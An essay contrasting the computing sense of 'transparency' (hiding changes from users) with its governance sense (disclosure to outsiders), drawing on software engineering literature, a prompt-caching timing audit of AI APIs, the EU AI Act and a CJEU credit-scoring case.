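# Two Meanings of Transparency: Hidden Changes in Computing and Open Information in AI Governance

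## How one word came to have two opposite uses

A software engineer takes "the upgrade was transparent to users" to mean that nobody noticed the upgrade, while a regulator takes it to mean that the company told everybody what it was changing. In computing, a part or a change is transparent if people can use the system without being aware of it. In politics, business and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), an institution or a system is transparent if outsiders can find out about it. Dictionaries list both uses a few lines apart. The entries that Encyclopedia.com collects under *transparent* include "open to public scrutiny" for an organisation and "functioning without the user being aware of its presence" for a process or interface in computing.

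Both uses of the word can apply to AI services. A company can replace the model that answers its customers' questions without changing the product's name or interface. Its engineers may call the replacement transparent because it is hidden from customers, while a regulator may call it opaque for the same reason.

### Interface and internals

Both uses depend on a division between the outside of a system and its inside. The outside is the interface, which consists of the inputs, outputs and promises through which people or programs use the system. The buttons and windows of a phone app are an interface for people. Programs also have interfaces for each other, made up of the requests one can send and the replies it can expect. The internals are everything behind the interface. In ordinary software, they are mostly code. An AI model's internals also include its weights, the numbers (often billions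 of them) that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. They also include any hidden instructions the company adds to a conversation, and the machines and software that run the model.

"Internals" therefore covers several things, and a person can know some of them without knowing others. The philosopher of science Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates knowledge of the algorithm, of the code that implements it, and of how that code ran on particular hardware and data. *Contextual Trust* (2023) applies her scheme to AI models. A white paper on the training procedure would give some insight into the algorithm, and the source code would show how programmers implemented it. Neither would show what happened in a particular run, which also depends on the input and the hardware. Someone with the source code may be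 able to work out the algorithm, but the reverse is rarely possible, since many different programs can implement the same algorithm.

Engineers deliberately keep interface and internals separate. The computer scientist David Parnas did much to make this a principle. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how programmers should divide a large program into parts so that it stays flexible and comprehensible. The answer software engineers took from his work is called information hiding. Each part's design decisions are hidden from the other parts, which rely only on its interface, so a programmer can change one part without changing the rest.

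This works only if everyone agrees on how the interface will behave, and much of what people rely on is never written down. In lecture slides from the University of Limerick, the Software Quality Research Laboratory (2003) gives the example of mailing-list software whose data format has a five-digit postal code and puts the house number before the street name. The format rests on the unstated assumption that every address is American. If a later change makes such an assumption false, the parts that relied on it have to change as well. A specification states which behaviour users of an interface may rely on, and a good one makes such assumptions explicit.

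Programs usually reach a commercial AI model through an endpoint, the network address and model name they send requests to. Suppose a hospital's software sends a doctor's notes to an endpoint and gets a summary back. The hospital sees the notes and the summary but not the weights, and it may have no way to tell which machine, or even which model, produced the summary. This is called black-box access because the hospital can only send queries and receive outputs. *Black Boxes* illustrates the idea with an addition program that takes the input "2 2" and returns "4" without revealing its code. Someone with white-box access can also inspect the internals. For an AI model, that might mean reading the weights or recording the intermediate values the model computes before it answers.

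### The pane and the view

Both uses of "transparent" draw on the image of glass. The word comes from the Latin for "through" and "appear". English speakers were using it to describe things one can see through by the fifteenth century, and figuratively by the sixteenth. Merriam-Webster explains it as "being so clear that objects can be seen distinctly".

A good window shows the garden and goes unnoticed itself. In a real window the two usually go together, because a noticeable streak also blocks the view. When people talk about computers, they disagree, usually without realising it, about what corresponds to the glass. Some treat the system as the glass, so they call it transparent when users don't notice it, while others treat the system as what is seen through the glass, so they call it transparent when people can see how it works.

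For the engineer, the component is the pane of glass, and the user looks through it at the task or service. The Free On-line Dictionary of Computing (FOLDOC), in its 1996 entry *transparent*, gives the example of the Domain Name System, which turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. A person types the name and sees the page, but not the lookup in between.

For the regulator, the system is what people look at through the glass. The glass is whatever separates outsiders from the system, such as the company's walls or the product's interface, and it is clear to the extent that published documents, records and inspections let people see past it. An engineer who calls an upgrade transparent therefore means that users see through it without noticing it, while a regulator means that outsiders can see the upgrade itself.

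Some people in software think their profession misuses the word. INNOQ's *What's in a Name*, a post on the software consultancy's website, objects that developers call the network "transparent" when a framework hides it from them, "although it means the opposite!" The post quotes the makers of a tool that saves a program's data to a database: "JPA makes persistence transparent to you, the developer". The objection is fair if the developer is trying to look at the network. But the developer is usually trying to reach a program on another machine, with the network in between, so calling the network transparent fits the word's Latin meaning.

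In computing, a component or change is transparent to a user when the user cannot notice it through the interface. In AI governance, a system is transparent to an audience when that audience can get the information it needs to judge the system. This can include information about the system's internals, but that is often not the most useful kind. A hospital manager deciding whether to keep an AI service may learn more from a dated list of changes than from a file of weights. Both definitions specify who the thing is transparent to, which everyday speech tends to leave out.

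### When hiding was a loss of transparency

Engineers have also used the word for something close to the reverse of hiding. Three years after his paper on modules, Parnas and the computer engineer Daniel Siewiorek (1975) used it this way in *Use of the concept of transparency*, which developed a method for evaluating the drawbacks of making programmers work with an abstraction of a machine instead of the real one. An abstraction here is a simplified layer on top of the machine, with its own set of commands.

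The blog post *Revisiting Parnas* (2009) summarises the measure, which applies to two levels of a system, such as hardware and the software that controls it. Transparency is the amount of the lower level's capability that remains available from the upper level. It is complete when a programmer working from the upper level can make the lower level do everything it could do if programmed directly. Any capability the programmer can no longer use is the loss. The post's example is a layer between a program and its database that allows the program only to select data. The database can also insert and delete records, but the program cannot make it do so through that layer.

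The post quotes Parnas and Siewiorek as writing that "loss of transparency is often one of the goals of a design". Complete transparency can make the upper level hard to build and slow to run. A designer may also want to withhold some capabilities. For example, a layer that permits only reading stops a careless program from wiping the records. The paper's section headings, as listed in the reprint in Parnas's *Software Fundamentals* (2001), include "Suggestive Transparency" and "Misleading Transparency", so Parnas and Siewiorek evidently did not think transparency was always good.

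The read-only layer shows how far this is from present usage. Suppose the owner replaces the database with one from another manufacturer, and every permitted query returns the same answer as before. An engineer today would call the swap transparent because no program on top of the layer can detect it. By the 1975 measure, the layer is not fully transparent before or after the swap, because programs cannot delete data through it. Parnas and Siewiorek were concerned with how much of the underlying system's capability remained usable from above, rather than whether a change to that system could be detected.

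Their usage is closer to the governance sense in one respect, because one looks through the upper level to see the lower one. But they were measuring capability rather than knowledge. A programmer might know everything about a database and still have no command for deleting a record.

The technical entries at Encyclopedia.com suggest how engineers got from "nothing is blocked" to "nothing is noticed". One entry calls a transmission path transparent if it passes a signal "without restricting or changing it". Such a path lets every signal through, as Parnas and Siewiorek would have required. Because the signal arrives unchanged, nobody at either end can tell from it that the path is there. Another entry describes a machine that works with 32-bit numbers although its arithmetic unit is only eight bits wide. If the 32-bit results are correct, the width of the unit is transparent. The narrow unit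 imposes no restriction that the program can detect, so it goes unnoticed. The entries give no dates for these uses, so the order in which they arose is a guess, but people could easily have moved from one to the other without deciding to.

In computing, "transparent" never came to mean only "hidden". FOLDOC's 1996 entry gives "Not visible, hidden" as the first meaning and "Fully defined, known, predictable" as the second. A system that is transparent in the second sense has an output that is a known function of its inputs, so users can predict its behaviour and depend on it. This is close to having a full and accurate specification, which a user could have without seeing the internals.

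### The personal computer

Personal computers brought the word from specialists to a much larger public while the machines themselves were changing. *From the Philosophy of the Open to the Ideology of the User-Friendly* (Emerson, 2012) traces the change from the expandable homebrew kits of the mid- to late 1970s to closed machines that their makers sold as "user-friendly".

In *What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers?*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle reports that in the 1980s most users who spoke of transparency meant an ability to "open the hood" and poke around, as with a traditional machine. From the middle of the decade, users of Apple's Macintosh meant that they could make things work without going below the surface of the screen, where their documents and programs appeared as attractive icons. One user said, "With the Mac, the system told me to stay on the surface".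 Turkle writes that this kind of transparency, "somewhat paradoxically", depended on complexity and opacity.

Turkle illustrates where this led with Tim, a thirteen-year-old playing SimLife, a game in which the player builds an ecosystem. The screen announces that his "orgot" is being eaten up. He does not know what an orgot is and plays on. Later his sea urchins die out, and he can neither explain why nor say how he might find out, but this does not bother him. Turkle thought that the Macintosh meaning had prevailed by the time she wrote, and that people who called something transparent meant they could easily see how to make it work, not that they knew why it worked.

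Turkle's account rests on observation and interviews. She doesn't count how many people used the word in each way, so "most" is best read as an experienced observer's impression. Her claim that the Macintosh meaning had also taken over ordinary language looks too strong. Merriam-Webster's recent examples, gathered automatically from the web, include two from April 2026, one about "public and transparent bargaining sessions" and one about a mayor who promises a transparent process for evaluating proposals. Neither is about ease of use. Still, if Turkle heard her users correctly, people used the same word within a few years, about the same kind of machine, to mean both being able to see how it worked and being able to use it without looking inside.

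Before the Macintosh, designers already had the idea that the ideal tool seems to disappear. Holtzblatt, Jones and Good (1988), in *Articulating the Experience of Transparency*, credit it to a 1982 article by Rutkowski in the magazine *Byte*. The three worked at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, and wanted evidence from users as well as theory. They watched people at work and asked them questions. One man, who produced data sheets for integrated circuits on a desktop publishing system, had to leave the program whenever he wanted to make major changes to the text. He opened a separate editor, waited, came back, erased the old text and imported the new. The researchers describe transparency as the absence of such disruptions, so that users stay in the flow of the work without having to think about the interface.

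This is transparency-in-use, which describes a person's experience and is easy to confuse with the computing sense. Another user told the researchers that a pop-up menu did not disrupt his work and that it held about 80 per cent of the commands he regularly used. He had certainly noticed the menu, but he did not have to think about it while he worked. When a change is transparent in the computing sense, there is nothing for either an expert or a beginner to notice.

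Hiding a computer's workings became the ideal soon after people had been building the machines from kits. Black's dissertation on the politics of software design, *Transparent cultures* (2014), dates the change to the early 1980s. Until then, he argues, designers assumed that users had some technical literacy. As the market grew, they dropped that assumption, hid the command prompt behind visual metaphors such as the desktop, and came to judge software by how invisible the computation was. Black's later article *Usable and Useful* (2020) traces the ideal to rival models of usability that IBM and Apple proposed when the public worried that personal computers were inaccessible. Apple contrasted the Macintosh with IBM's rationalism by promising a machine that "just worked". In Smithsonian Magazine's *Forty Years Ago the Mac Triggered a Revolution in User Experience*, a scholar of human-computer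 interaction recalls more fondly that owners were not supposed to dig into the box and did not need to.

Black writes that transparency in design, in contrast to its political connotations, is "a strategy of withholding technical information". That wording makes the practice sound more sinister than it need be, and his own case studies complicate it. Linux, the open-source operating system, hides much of its structure, as commercial software does, but its designers let users bypass the hiding and configure core mechanisms that Apple and Microsoft keep closed. After studying the source code of sixty versions of the web browser Firefox, Black also concluded that transparent design often leads to large changes that users do not notice, as long as the interface stays roughly the same. But anyone could have inspected those changes, because Firefox's code was public.

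Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, seem to have been unusual in discussing both meanings together. In information management and in business and information ethics, they write, "transparency" tends to refer to the visibility of information, especially the possibility of accessing what somebody has deliberately disclosed. In computer science it is more likely to refer to "a condition of information invisibility", as when people call an application transparent to the user. They describe the two meanings as "irreconcilable and hence potentially misleading", but give no argument that they cannot be reconciled. They use the disclosure meaning for the rest of their paper.

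Turilli and Floridi note that an operating system often discloses information about itself to its users, such as whether there are new upgrades to install. They count this as information transparency, though of an ethically neutral kind. In the computing sense, however, an upgrade is no longer transparent once the system notifies users about it. Turilli and Floridi warn that the double meaning could mislead people, but they give no example of anyone who was misled.

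## The computing sense: a change the user cannot notice

Engineers worked out the computing sense most carefully for distributed systems, in which programs on several machines work together as one service. These systems have problems that a single machine does not. The machines may store data in different ways, any of them can break down while the rest carry on, and operators move programs from one to another. In the 1990s the standards bodies ISO and IEC and the telecommunications body ITU-T published a framework for building such systems, the Reference Model of Open Distributed Processing (RM-ODP). According to its overview, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Open Distributed Processing — Reference model* (1998), designers can solve each of these problems themselves or choose a standard mechanism for it. The mechanism provides what the standard calls a distribution transparency, which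 lets designers write the rest of the program as though the problem did not exist.

The clause *Properties of systems and objects* defines transparency as hiding the possible behavior of parts of a distributed system "from a particular user". That user may be a person at a screen, a developer writing an application, or an engineer building the functions underneath it.

Another clause, *Framework*, defines eight kinds. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from the standard.

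| Kind | What the mechanism hides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Differences in how machines represent data and call operations | A phone app reads a balance from a mainframe that stores numbers in another format. |
| Failure | The failure and recovery of a component | A server crashes during a card payment, and the payment still goes through. |
| Location | Where a component is | A program prints to "accounts printer" without the address of any machine. |
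| Migration | A component's move, from the component itself | An operator moves a running program to a quieter machine, and its calculation continues. |
| Persistence | The shutting down and restoring of a component | The system shuts down an idle shopping basket and restores it at the customer's next click. |
| Relocation | A component's move, from whatever is connected to it | A chat service moves to another machine, and nobody has to reconnect. |
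| Replication | The use of several copies behind one interface | Three copies of a file behave like one file. |
| Transaction | The coordination that keeps components consistent | A transfer debits one account and credits another or does neither, and its programmer writes no code to coordinate them. |

The revised edition of this part of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Open distributed processing — Reference model* (2009), kept the same eight.

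The standard describes distribution transparency as selective, and designers choose which kinds to assume and where in the system to apply them. Under *ODP distribution transparency*, the clause on how to achieve each kind, a designer who wants to hide a component's migration can still restrict where the component can move, for security reasons, and limit the delay users experience when they interact with it.

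### One file on three machines

Suppose a wholesaler keeps its price list on three machines so that the list survives if one of them breaks. A clerk's program should be able to use the copies as if they were a single file. The designer first specifies how available and how fast the file has to be. The system then makes the copies, gives them a single interface, and attaches a "relocator", which tracks their locations. The clerk's program requests "prices" without addressing a particular copy.

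Reading is easy because any up-to-date copy can supply the data, but changes are harder. Suppose an item costs £10, and one clerk sets the price to £12 just as another raises it by 10 per cent. A copy that receives the £12 price first ends up at £13.20. A copy that receives the increase first goes to £11 and then to £12. The copies now hold different prices, so a clerk who reads the price twice may get two different answers, which would never happen with one file. RM-ODP's replication function therefore delivers every change to every copy in the same order, so the clerks all see the same price, even though they may not know whose change went first.

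In *Lazy Replication*, Ladin, Liskov and colleagues note that forcing operations into the same order at every site takes a lot of work, and they propose an alternative for services such as mail and bulletin boards. Two unrelated emails from different senders, for example, could reach two copies of a mail service in different orders and nobody would mind. Designers can avoid much of this work by finding out which differences their users would notice.

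If one of the wholesaler's machines breaks, the other two keep responding, and the clerks carry on. Under the standard, designers list the failures that a component must not exhibit, and the mechanism has to deal with only those. The list might include the loss of one machine but not a fire that destroys all three.

The ISO/IEC standard's section on failure transparency even requires some services to let their users find out about a failure. A service may recover from a crash by going back to a saved copy of its state, called a checkpoint. Suppose a service saves its state at 2:00, accepts an order at 2:05, and crashes at 2:10. When it restarts from the checkpoint, it has no record of the order, but the customer's program still treats the order as due for delivery. The standard therefore requires a service that relies on checkpoints alone to give its clients a way to detect the restart, because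 their information about the service may be out of date.

The replication is transparent to the clerks but not to the wholesaler's system administrator, who has to see all three copies to repair them.

### An exact test

RM-ODP also contains most of what one needs for a precise test, under the name "behavioural compatibility". According to *Specification concepts*, one object is behaviourally compatible with another if it can replace it "without the environment being able to notice the difference", judged by a set of criteria. If the environment is an observer and the criteria are a specification, the test becomes:

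*Replacing A with B is transparent to an observer, relative to a specification, if nothing the observer can check within that specification tells A and B apart.*

Let *C* be the set of checks that users of A could make through the interface and that the specification covers. Replacing A with B is transparent if *c*(A) = *c*(B) for every check *c* in *C*. If a check's results vary by chance, they must have the same probability distribution for A and B.

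Suppose a service looks up each answer in a database and replies in 200 milliseconds. Its owner then adds a cache, which stores recent answers, and the same answer now takes 20 milliseconds. If the specification covers only the answers, the change passes because the answers are identical. If it also requires a response time of 200 milliseconds, plus or minus 10, the change fails. If it instead sets a maximum of 500 milliseconds, both versions pass. RM-ODP leaves this choice to the designer, since the contracts it describes may cover delay and the probability of failure but don't have to.

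The cache could also return wrong answers. If the database changes and the cache keeps returning the old value, the two versions give different answers, and every reasonable specification covers the answers.

Under the test, a replacement may be transparent in only one direction. Suppose B does everything A does and also has a new search command. Users of A lose nothing when B arrives, but anyone who has started to use the search command will notice if the owner goes back to A. Transparent changes can also add up to a noticeable one. If an observer cannot detect a delay of less than 50 milliseconds, an owner can slow the service by 40 milliseconds three times without any single step being noticeable. The service is then 120 milliseconds slower than at the start, which the observer could detect by comparing it with the original. The standard notes that behavioural compatibility need not be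 symmetric or transitive, which allows for both possibilities.

The test also separates whether a change violates the specification from whether anybody could notice it, two questions that engineers often treat as one. A user with a stopwatch can tell 20 milliseconds from 200 even if the specification doesn't cover response time. The plain definition, that a change is transparent when the user cannot notice it through the interface, is the strictest version of the test because it treats everything the interface reveals as part of the specification.

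### Finding a cache with a clock

Some commercial AI services use prompt caching, which alters the timing of answers but leaves their content almost unchanged. A language model has to process the whole of a prompt, the text a user sends it, before it can begin to reply. To avoid repeating this work, a company may store the intermediate results. If a later prompt begins with the same words, the model can reuse the results for that part and start its reply sooner.

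Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and early October 2024. They had only black-box access, so they sent prompts and timed the replies. Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, so it was practically impossible that anyone had already sent a similar one. They requested only one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, so that almost all the time measured was spent processing the prompt.

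For each test, the researchers measured 250 response times for new prompts, which could not be in a cache, and 250 for prompts they had tried to cache by sending them, or others with the same beginning, up to 25 times. Without caching, the two sets of times should have the same distribution. The researchers reported caching only if the prepared prompts were faster by a margin that would arise by chance less than once in a hundred million tests, and they used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on the same service. A test cost at most $8.44 on the chat models.

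The researchers first sent the same prompt twice from the same account. Where that revealed a cache, they tried pairs of prompts that shared the first 95 per cent and then differed. They sent each pair from one account, then from two accounts in the same organisation, and finally from unconnected accounts. They detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At seven of these, unconnected customers shared a cache, so a customer could in principle learn from a fast reply that somebody else had recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The researchers also tried to reconstruct other people's prompts word by word, but could not in practice.

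The positive results are credible because, on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the tests found cache sharing within an organisation but not beyond it, as both companies' documentation stated. The negative results are weaker evidence. DeepSeek offered caching and reported in each reply how many tokens had come from the cache, yet the researchers found no significant difference in its response times. Other providers with negative results may also have had caches that the timing tests missed.

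Gu and colleagues also used response times to infer an unpublished detail about the design of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. This is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that programs can use to compare it with other texts. Most current language models are Transformers, which process each token by relating it to other tokens. In a "decoder-only" Transformer, each token draws only on the ones before it, so the results for the beginning of a text can be reused when the ending changes. In an "encoder", each token draws on the whole text, so changing the ending changes the results for the beginning too. The OpenAI model was faster on texts that shared a beginning but had different endings. Its output changed with the ending, so the service was not just returning a stored answer. The researchers concluded that if the model is a Transformer, it must be decoder-only.

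When the researchers sent the embedding model the same text several times, the numbers in the fast replies usually differed slightly from those in the normal ones, on the order of 0.0001 to 0.00001. The researchers suspect that the company stored the intermediate results at lower precision. Customers who search documents by similarity would hardly ever notice, but a customer whose specification required identical numbers would have grounds for complaint, so the cache could fail the test on answers as well as on timing.

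In October 2024, the researchers told the providers what they had found, then waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. Gu and colleagues discuss, as one remedy, delaying the fast replies until they take as long as the slow ones, which would make the cache transparent again even to a user who times the replies. Customers would lose the extra speed, but the provider would still save processing.

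### Why engineers hide things

Parnas used a small indexing program to argue for hiding design decisions. The program takes lines of text, produces every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the shifts in alphabetical order. Parnas divided the program into parts in two ways. The conventional division had separate parts for reading, shifting, sorting and printing, and these parts shared tables of data. In the alternative, each part hid a design decision from the others, such as how the computer stores the lines.

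He then listed decisions that a programmer might well want to revise, such as holding all the lines in main memory and packing the characters four to a unit of storage. Changing either decision would require changes to every part of the conventional program, but only to the part of the alternative that stores the lines. The alternative's sorting part was designed so that "a user could not detect when the alphabetization was actually done". A later programmer could sort everything at the start or sort each item on request, without changing the other parts.

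Parnas identified a design error in his own program. He had hidden how the program produced the shifts but had specified their order. This ruled out a simpler version that would produce the shifts already in alphabetical order, so that the sorting part would have nothing to do. Each property that a designer guarantees gives users one more thing to check, so engineers can make fewer changes without users noticing.

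His evidence was a worked example and some class projects, and he called his view that the alternative program was easier to understand a "subjective judgment". He also warned that the program could run much more slowly unless programmers built it in an unusual way, because its parts call each other so often. But the argument that changes stay local needs no measurements, because it follows from which parts use which decisions.

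### Failures that nobody can hide

By the early 1990s many designers wanted to extend this kind of hiding to the network. A programmer would write the same code to use an object (a bundle of data and the operations on it) whether it was in the same program or on another continent. Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994) argued in *A Note on Distributed Computing* that this was a mistake. They worked at Sun Microsystems, whose network file system was one of their main examples.

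Waldo and colleagues identified four differences between local and remote objects. Remote calls were then between 10,000 and 100,000 times slower than local calls. A program cannot use an ordinary memory address to reach another machine's memory. Remote objects must handle simultaneous requests from independent machines, with no common operating system to put them in order. And part of a distributed system can fail while the rest continues. Waldo and colleagues accepted that engineers might one day mask the differences in speed and memory access, but thought it was not even logically possible to mask those in concurrency and partial failure without unacceptable consequences.

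Partial failure is the clearest case. When a program calls a function on its own machine, the function returns, something fails that the operating system can detect, or everything stops together. When it calls a function on a remote machine and gets no reply, it cannot determine whether the machine has crashed or the network link has broken. The remote machine may have done the work before the link broke, or may never have received the request.

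"A Note on Distributed Computing" describes a programmer who buys a well-tested queue for passing jobs from one program to another. His application keeps crashing because requests to the queue time out, so he makes it retry each request until one succeeds. The crashes stop, but some jobs now run two, three or four times because some requests that timed out had reached the queue. A better queue would not help, since it could not tell a repeated request from a new, identical job. Each request needs an identifying number, and the standard interface has no place for one.

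Sun's network file system, NFS, had the same trouble on a larger scale. It let programs use files on another machine through the commands they already used for local ones. Administrators could choose what happened when the other machine stopped responding. With a "soft mount", the program received an error, and programs that did not expect such errors could easily corrupt their files. With a "hard mount", the program froze until the machine came back, and one crash could freeze workstations that seemed to have nothing to do with it. Most administrators chose hard mounts. "A Note on Distributed Computing" nevertheless called NFS arguably the most successful distributed application yet produced. Imperfect transparency can therefore still be useful, at least on small, centrally managed networks, which the paper argued were the only ones where NFS worked well.

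Waldo and colleagues concluded that engineers should keep the difference between local and remote objects visible, so that programmers remember to plan for failures. This conflicts less with RM-ODP than it seems to. RM-ODP's designers list the failures they mean to hide and add mechanisms to hide them, and in the checkpoint case they must let clients detect the failures they cannot hide. Waldo and colleagues refute the idea that engineers can keep an interface designed for a single machine, put a network behind it, and rely on better implementation to solve the remaining problems. Adding request numbers to the queue's interface, for example, lets the queue discard duplicate requests without users noticing.

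### Leaks and unwritten promises

The programmer Joel Spolsky made a more general claim in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002): "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, the method computers use to send web pages and email reliably over the internet. TCP relies on another method, IP, which may lose messages or deliver them out of order. TCP checks what arrives, gets missing messages sent again, and puts everything in order, so that programs have a reliable connection. But TCP can do nothing if someone cuts the cable, and everything becomes slow if the network is overloaded.

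The test helps sort his examples. Some databases answer a query much faster if the programmer adds a condition that follows from the others. The added condition cannot change the answer, so a specification that covers only answers is still satisfied. His example of lost email is more serious because the failure changes the result as well as the speed. A company keeps its users' home directories, including the files that specify where to forward their email, on a remote machine. If that machine is down when a message arrives, the mail system finds no forwarding file and does not forward the message.

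Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* includes a reply that Spolsky's law of leaky abstractions is "overly dogmatic". According to the reply, software for arithmetic on very large numbers gives exactly the same results whatever kind of multiplication the processor has built in, and without abstractions all code would be interdependent and impossible to maintain. The reply is right about the results, though timing the software might still reveal a difference between two processors. Spolsky did not advise programmers to give up abstractions, but he complained that they save time working and not time learning, because a programmer who has never studied the lower level is helpless when the abstraction fails to hide it.

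Users can also make a hidden change noticeable by relying on behaviour that nobody promised. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* quotes the Google engineer Hyrum Wright's observation that, with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the contract promises. Hash tables, for example, are a common way to store items so that a program can find them quickly. The order in which the items come out depends on the table's internal arithmetic, and the documentation may warn programmers not to rely on it. Some do so anyway, often without realising. A programmer might run a report, see "apples, pears, plums", and write an automatic check that expects that order. When the library's maintainers improve the arithmetic, the order changes and the check fails, even though they never promised a particular order.

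Hyrum's law is surely an exaggeration if "all" behaviour is taken literally. It came from one engineer's experience of changing widely used code, not from a count of how often such changes break things. But it identifies a real weakness in judging transparency by the specification alone, especially where the specification covers little of what users depend on. For example, the owner of an AI model may promise a format for the replies but hardly anything about their content. The maintainers of the hash table could promise to keep the order, but then they could not improve the arithmetic. Or they could shuffle the items at random on every run, so that a programmer who relied on the order would soon discover the mistake.

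## The governance sense: information that outsiders can check

A patient, a doctor and a regulator can all ask for transparency about the same AI system and want different things. To allow for this, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, say there is transparency when relevant and understandable information about some X is available and accessible to an audience A, and is sufficient for A's purpose P.

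At the hospital that uses an AI service to summarise doctors' notes, a patient deciding whether to ask for a human check mainly needs to know that a machine wrote the summary. A doctor deciding which summaries to check needs to know how often the service gets a dose wrong and which kinds of notes it handles badly. A regulator who suspects that the service does worse on patients who speak little English needs error rates for different groups, or permission to run tests.

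The regulator needs different information again if her purpose changes. If she wants to find out whether the developer trained the model on patients' records without permission, she needs to know where the training data came from, and error rates won't help. If X is the hospital's procedure rather than the AI service, she needs to know whether anybody reads the summaries before they go into patients' files, which nobody could learn from the model's weights. Hayes and colleagues call this transparency "concerning" an algorithm, as opposed to transparency "of" it. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites a report on "algorithmic transparency" that lists seven things to address. Only one is the algorithm, and the others are data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage.

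Under this definition, transparency also differs from willingness to disclose. Hayes and colleagues give three reasons why outsiders may not understand an algorithm: its owner keeps it secret, most people lack the skill to read it, and some machine-learning systems are too complex even for experts. Publishing the code removes only the secrecy. A company can therefore disclose its code willingly and still leave its customers unable to understand the algorithm. A leak can also make a secretive company more transparent against its will.

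ISO and IEC defined distribution transparency as hiding, but for AI they define transparency as making information available. Their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines the term separately for organisations and systems. An organisation is transparent if it communicates its activities and decisions to the relevant stakeholders in a way they can understand. A system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders, which can include its performance, limitations, components, design choices and data sources. "Relevant stakeholders" corresponds to A, but the definition never mentions a purpose, so the word "appropriate" has to stand in for P. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) covers X in more detail, with a taxonomy of what one might disclose about an AI system, from its context of use down to its models and datasets. Neither standard requires access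 to a system's internals for transparency.

### What the EU AI Act makes visible

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires different disclosures to different audiences. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and AI safety components in regulated products. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The dates below are those in force in December 2026.

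| What becomes visible | Duty | Audience | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| That AI is in use | Article 50(1) and (3) | People who talk to a chatbot, or whom a system sorts by biometric data or reads for emotion | 2 August 2026 |
| That an output is machine-made | Article 50(2) and (4) | Detection software, viewers and readers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| A high-risk system's capabilities and limits | Article 13 | Organisations that use the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
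| A general-purpose model's capabilities and limits | Article 53, Annex XII | Companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025 |
| How the developer built and tested that model | Article 53, Annex XI | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 |
| A summary of its training content | Article 53 | The public | 2 August 2025 |
| A high-risk system's source code | Article 74(13) | Authorities, as a last resort | 2 August 2026, before most of the duties it helps to enforce |

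Article 50 requires the least disclosure, and none of it tells people how the system works. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, such as an invisible watermark. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. These duties apply whatever the system's risk class, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes. The European Commission has published guidelines on them, and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions a voluntary code of practice on marking.

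Article 13 comes closest to the X, A, P definition. The developer of a high-risk system must make the system clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. For example, an employer who buys software to rank job applicants should receive instructions that cover its intended purpose, its accuracy, when it may cause harm, the data it needs and how staff should oversee it. The instructions must also cover any changes the developer planned in advance. Rejected applicants are not part of this audience, but a separate article gives them a right to an explanation.

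Employers do not yet have that right to instructions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* gives lifts and robot-assisted surgical devices as examples of these products.

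Article 53 covers general-purpose models and distinguishes more finely between who receives which information. The developer must tell both the authorities and the companies that build on a model about its architecture and number of parameters (roughly, its number of weights). The authorities can also ask about the computing power and energy used in training. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the documents for authorities and business customers, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary, because nobody can read the training content off the weights. The authorities could not enforce Article 53 at first. Massa, Grech and Scicluna date the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market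 before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act also lets authorities, but no one else, inspect a system's internals. They can demand a high-risk system's source code when documents and tests have not settled whether the system complies and they need the code to decide. The Omnibus extends this power to the AI Office for the systems it supervises, and lets the office order companies to provide access to those systems and explain them.

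### A formula is not an explanation

Being able to inspect a system's internals may not give an outsider enough transparency. A version of this issue reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people like her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet Austria told her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

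CK learns little from being told that the factors are weighted equally, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the score is the average of four factors, her values are 80, 70, 20 and 10, and the operator requires at least 50. Her score is 45. The company's statement is true, but she cannot tell which factors counted against her. Now suppose the company tells her that she received the 20 for having lived at her current address for one year, and that five years would have earned her 60. Her score would then have been 55. If she has lived there for five years, she knows to contest the one-year figure.

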